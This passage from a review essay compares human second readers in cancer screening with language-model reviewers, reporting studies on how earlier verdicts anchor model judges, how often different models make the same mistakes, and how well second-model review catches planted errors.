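The second readers' sensitivity started at almost the same level in both cases, but it rose by over 6 percentage points when a radiologist read first and by less than 2 when the AI did. The AI also raised many more false alarms than the radiologists did, which could have made second readers quicker to dismiss its flags, including correct ones. The result is evidence of influence only to the extent that the second readers knew the first verdict.

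A screening programme could run the missing trial without much disruption. MASAI's software already assigned mammograms to groups at random and controlled what appeared on the radiologist's screen. It could hide the AI score for a random half of the mammograms until the radiologist had entered a verdict, then reveal it and record any change to the verdict. Differences in recalls and cancers found would emerge first. Detecting a difference in interval cancers would probably require several programmes to pool their results.

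## Experiments with language-model reviewers

A language-model reviewer is a language model that checks or scores a piece of work, often another model's. Companies use these reviewers to filter text, to decide whether a draft needs another revision, and to score answers when they train new models. Researchers can experiment on them more easily than on radiologists, because they can give a model the same text twice, once with an earlier verdict and once without, and the model has no memory of the first reading. Elmore and colleagues, who studied dermatopathologists, had to wait at least a year between readings.

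Two questions from the research on human reviewers apply directly to language models. Does seeing an earlier verdict influence a model's judgement, and do models that work separately make mistakes on the same cases?

### A low earlier score

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. Another model generated the texts, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and they were meant to be competent but not exceptional. A score of 4 or more counted as acceptance.

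In the basic condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. In a second condition, it also described the text as a revision. In a third, it added an attempt number and an earlier score, without revealing that the score was a random number below 4 and contained no information about the text. The researchers ran every combination 100 times at each of four levels of output randomness. Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 gave a usable score.

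| Model | Change in average score with the earlier score shown | Change in acceptance rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For every model except Llama 3.1 8B, the 95% confidence interval for the change in score lies below zero. Neither of the two increases in acceptance was statistically significant. The interval for Claude is wide (−1.14 to −0.25) because there were only 20 texts. Repeating each evaluation hundreds of times gives precise results for those texts but does little to reduce uncertainty about how the models would treat others.

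Besides the earlier score, the full-information prompt included the attempt number and said that the text was a revision. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's scores averaged 5.00 in the basic condition, 4.80 when the prompt said only that the text was a revision, and 4.36 with the full information. The revision wording therefore accounted for almost a third of the drop, and the rest could come from the earlier score, the attempt number or both.

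For that text, an earlier score of 3.9 had about the same effect as one of 1.0. In the usual form of anchoring, the lower score would have pulled the judgement down further. GPT-4.1 may have reacted to learning that an earlier attempt had failed, rather than to the score itself. For a summary, however, GPT-4.1's own score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score.

Reacting to an earlier score can be reasonable, because a genuine score would be evidence about the text and the models had no indication that this one was random. The experiment shows that the models' judgements were not independent. It doesn't show that they became less accurate, because nobody knows the right scores for these 20 texts.

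The effect was weakest for code review, where scores fell by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three kinds of task. Code may give a reviewer something more definite to check, though five texts are too few to establish this. This explanation would fit a result by Temkit, cited in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026). Across 12 models, the tone of earlier turns in a conversation influenced later judgements most when the model was uncertain about the item. Similarly, seeing the first verdict affected Dutch mammogram readers most when the finding was not very suspicious.

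### Wrong labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 cases from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns comply with rules. People had labelled each case as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older model, Llama 3 8B, had classified 219 of the cases correctly and 222 incorrectly.

GPT-4.1 classified all 441 items again, with and without a label from an earlier classification. For the 222 items an older model had misclassified, the label was that model's wrong answer. For the other 219, the researchers chose a wrong label at random.

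| Cases | GPT-4.1 correct, no label shown | GPT-4.1 correct, wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|
| 222 that the older model got wrong | 48 (21.6%) | 25 (11.3%) |
| 219 that the older model got right | 167 (76.3%) | 150 (68.5%) |

Showing the wrong label prevented 48% of the corrections. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 cases in the second group correctly on its own, but it changed 17 of them (10.18%) to the wrong label it was shown. The revision wording cannot explain the lost corrections, because GPT-4.1 made 51 corrections when the prompt mentioned only a revision.

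Like the results of the skin-biopsy trial, these results measure influence and cannot show whether GPT-4.1 would be more accurate overall without the labels. On its own, GPT-4.1 misclassified 52 of the cases that the older model had got right. Showing it the older model's correct labels might have prevented some of those mistakes, and preventing at least 23 would have offset the 23 lost corrections, but the researchers did not test this.

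Even then, the two models together would have been less useful. When GPT-4.1 worked without labels, at least one of the two models was right in 267 of the 441 cases. When it saw the older model's real labels, the number was 244, whatever happens in the second group. GPT-4.1 also repeated the older model's wrong label 181 times instead of 146. Someone comparing the two models' answers would have no reason to recheck those cases, because the answers match. Kerr and colleagues' unblinded pathologists likewise made more unanimous mistakes.

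### Telling the model to ignore the verdict

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to disregard the earlier verdict. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested one such instruction, and also asked the model to reason step by step before answering.

The warning had mixed results. In the 219 cases with randomly chosen wrong labels, GPT-4.1 was equally accurate whether or not it saw the label, and only 7 of 163 correct answers changed to the wrong label. But when it saw the older model's actual errors, it still made fewer corrections (50 instead of 66). When it scored a summary, seeing the earlier score lowered its rating by 0.46 with the warning and 0.43 without it.

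Step-by-step reasoning increased the drop for that summary to 0.63 and did not clearly help with the compliance cases. Both numerical tests used only one text and one model, so the results may not apply to others.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested models, including GPT-5.5, that checked documents with the help of a record that could be incomplete. When the models relied on the record, they missed problems they had caught with only the texts. Warning them that the record was incomplete had a drawback, but it restored most or all of the lost catches for GPT-5.5 and a Gemini model. A Claude model recovered seven of eight, though this was not statistically significant.

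False alarms also came back, to about the level seen with the texts alone. The models seem to have stopped using the record instead of weighing it against the texts. If so, a warning has much the same effect as leaving the record out, and leaving it out is simpler and more reliable when the reviewer does not need the record.

### Reviewers that change too much

A model can see an earlier answer and still disagree with it. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 answered 786 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. Two other models then read its answers and explanations and gave their own answers. Each of these reviewers had answered 803 of the questions correctly when working alone.

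| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 93 | 66 | 813 |

Haiku 4.5 did worse after reading the draft than either model had done alone, because it rejected too many correct answers. GPT-5.4 mini corrected slightly fewer errors but made far fewer correct answers wrong. The difference cannot be attributed only to seeing the draft, since the task also changed from answering a question to reviewing an answer. Still, the results show that a model's accuracy when working alone is a poor guide to its value as a reviewer.

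The same paper shows that agreement does not guarantee accuracy. In a test on 48 forecasts of electricity demand in Singapore, two ways of producing the final answers agreed on 43. Each was correct on only eight, so at least 35 of the shared answers were wrong.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Models can also agree on a wrong answer when they haven't seen each other's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made them.

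When Kim and colleagues used one language model's answers to mark another's, the marking model gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own. It therefore overestimated the accuracy of models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

Their 60% measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models are wrong on the same questions, which the 60% does not show. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer for each of 1,000 items.

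The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula for the effective number of reviewers, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine equally accurate but independent models would have reached about 94%.

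Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that chose the better of two answers. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, and the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. They also tested much more capable models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

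| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven model families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading and five small models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three leading models were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made many of the same mistakes. If two models each err on 8% of items and their errors correlate at 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8% of items. The second model catches only 40% of the first one's errors, compared with the 92% it would catch if their errors were independent.

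A mixed panel made errors that were more independent, but it was not always more accurate. On the main test set, the three leading models reached 93.3% by majority vote, and the mixed panel of eleven reached 91.5%. On a second test set, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%. As with doctors, weaker members can lower a group's accuracy even if they make different mistakes from the others.

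Adding many more models does not seem to help much. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports an effective number of only 2.0 to 2.2 for a panel of 32 models on language tasks like Kohli's. Replacing some of the strongest models, whose errors overlapped, with weaker ones could improve both accuracy and independence.

### Are these really errors?

Some of the correlation between models' errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose each item has two possible answers, 3% of the reference answers are wrong, and two models each misjudge 5% of items independently. Both models will usually be marked wrong on the mislabelled items, so their measured errors will have a correlation of about 0.33. This matters most for very accurate models, because mislabelled items make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

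Kohli's results could also reflect a difference in convention. Judged against the human majority, the models chose "contradiction" too often. Wrongly choosing it accounted for half of the confusions on items that all nine models got wrong, although it was the correct answer for only 16.5% of items. If the models share a threshold that differs from the human majority's, adding more votes will not correct it, as with the pathologists' cut-offs for skin lesions.

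How difficult people found the items explained little of the models' correlation. Kohli grouped the items by how much the 100 people had disagreed, and these groupings accounted for only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent models, or 14% with finer groups. Language models may share difficulties that people don't have, similar to those Eckhardt and Lee described among programmers.

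Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine models. But this comparison favours people because the human majority defined the correct answer, so any mistake that most people made counted as correct.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examines the confident errors of two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The researchers took 84 of each decision model's most confident errors and checked how three language models had separately judged the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0% of the time and as the Decider 86.5% of the time. Independent errors would have produced about half as many matches.

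The labels may again be partly responsible, since 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors on items rated by several people were on items where the raters disagreed. Letting a decision model handle the cases it was confident about and sending the rest to one of these language models mainly saved money. The gain in accuracy was disappointing, at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single reviewer.

### A second review by the same or a different model

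Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a different model makes a better second reviewer. The models reviewed ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean and each with five planted errors. According to the experiment's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written all 30. Song compared reviews by the same model in a new session with reviews by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

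One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The 14-percentage-point difference was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 7 to 22 points).

| Planted errors | Number |
|---|---|
| Found by both Claude and GPT-5.4 | 35 |
| Found only by Claude | 21 |
| Found only by GPT-5.4 | 29 |
| Found by neither | 65 |

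GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Its single review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, but the difference was not significant. The results therefore do not separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a stronger one. The weakest Gemini model gave no advantage over Claude reviewing its own work.

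The paper has a single author, Song, and its Claude reviews came from earlier work that had not been peer reviewed. Song had only transcriptions of the reviews, not the original output, and excluded one run of self-reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the program that had created the files. The remaining Claude records are unverified.

The scoring may have put Claude at a disadvantage because a program matched findings to errors partly by comparing their wording with Korean descriptions of the errors, and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English. Results also varied between the three runs of Claude reviews, which found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across different combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. The main comparison uses the best result for each kind of pair. The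 size of the difference is therefore less certain than its direction.

### How the human findings carry over

GPT-4.1 rejected 34% of the older model's wrong labels when it could not see them and 18% when it could. English mammogram readers also rejected fewer of their colleagues' decisions to recall a patient when they could see those decisions. The sizes of the two effects are not directly comparable, because all of the labels were wrong but some of the recalls were right.

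In the scoring experiment, the models saw only low earlier scores, which made the models stricter. The researchers did not test whether a high earlier score might lead a reviewer to let faults through, which is the case that matters most for catching them.

As with human readers, blinding does not stop models from finding the same cases hard. The correlation of 0.56 among the three leading models falls within the range of 0.46 to 0.72 implied by human readers' screening records. The human figures are rough and cover only missed cancers, so they do not show whether models or human readers are more independent.

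Song's mixed pair finds 85 errors under the "either" rule and 35 under the "both" rule. But fewer than a third of the findings in a typical review matched a planted error. Some of the others may be genuine, unplanted faults, and the rest are false alarms. Acting on every finding from either reviewer would therefore create a lot of extra checking, as it does in screening.

Bui and Mai treated the reviewer's answer as final, which is risky when the reviewer overturns many correct answers. On 220 questions, only one of Haiku 4.5 and the original model answered correctly. If an arbiter picked the right answer in 70% of those cases, the number of correct answers would rise from 762 to 818, more than the draft or either reviewer achieved alone.

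Arbitrating disagreements cannot catch a mistake that both models make. *JuryProbe* (2026) sends some claims accepted by a panel for checking against sources when the panel's members are likely to share a mistake. This check is designed to catch misses, unlike the arbitration in some English centres of cases that both readers marked for recall.

### Where the comparison with people fails

Two runs of one model are more like one person reading twice than like two readers. In Song's experiment, two sessions with the same model shared 52–62% of their combined findings, compared with 37–46% for sessions with different models. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were more highly correlated between two versions of a model that differed only in the random seed used for training (0.36 to 0.39) than between different models (0.24 on average).

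Repeated readings by one person helped in the chest X-ray study, but repeated readings by one model may add nothing. When Rao and Callison-Burch sent the same items to the Decider again minutes later, it gave identical answers every time. Using another company's model doesn't guarantee different errors either. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

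Models have no seniority, so the deference to experienced colleagues seen in Scotland has no exact equivalent, but the name attached to a text can still affect their judgments. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite an experiment in which models' agreement with the same text fell from 95% to 15% depending on the source it was attributed to. Models also do not get tired, but order can matter if they judge several items in one conversation. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* cites evidence that models rate a document as less relevant after seeing highly relevant ones. Judging each item in a separate conversation avoids this.

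Blinding is also much easier to enforce than in English screening, because a model can see a verdict only if it is in the prompt or in files or tools the model can access. Song could not rule out such access for GPT-5.4, which ran in a program that could read files.

### How current the results are

Most of the evidence on how models react to seeing another reviewer's verdict comes from older models. The eight in the scoring experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may react differently. The experiment gives little basis for predicting how, because two of the most capable models it tested changed their scores the most, while a small Llama model barely changed its scores. GPT-5.5's response to an incomplete record suggests that newer models can still rely too heavily on information in a prompt, but they may treat another reviewer's verdict differently from a record.

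The evidence on shared errors is more recent. Kohli's panel used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Hossain and colleagues found a higher correlation among leading models from 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then repeated the test with a more expensive model from each company. The more expensive models still gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 94.8% of Jev's most confident errors, and the same wrong answer as the Decider in 79.8%.
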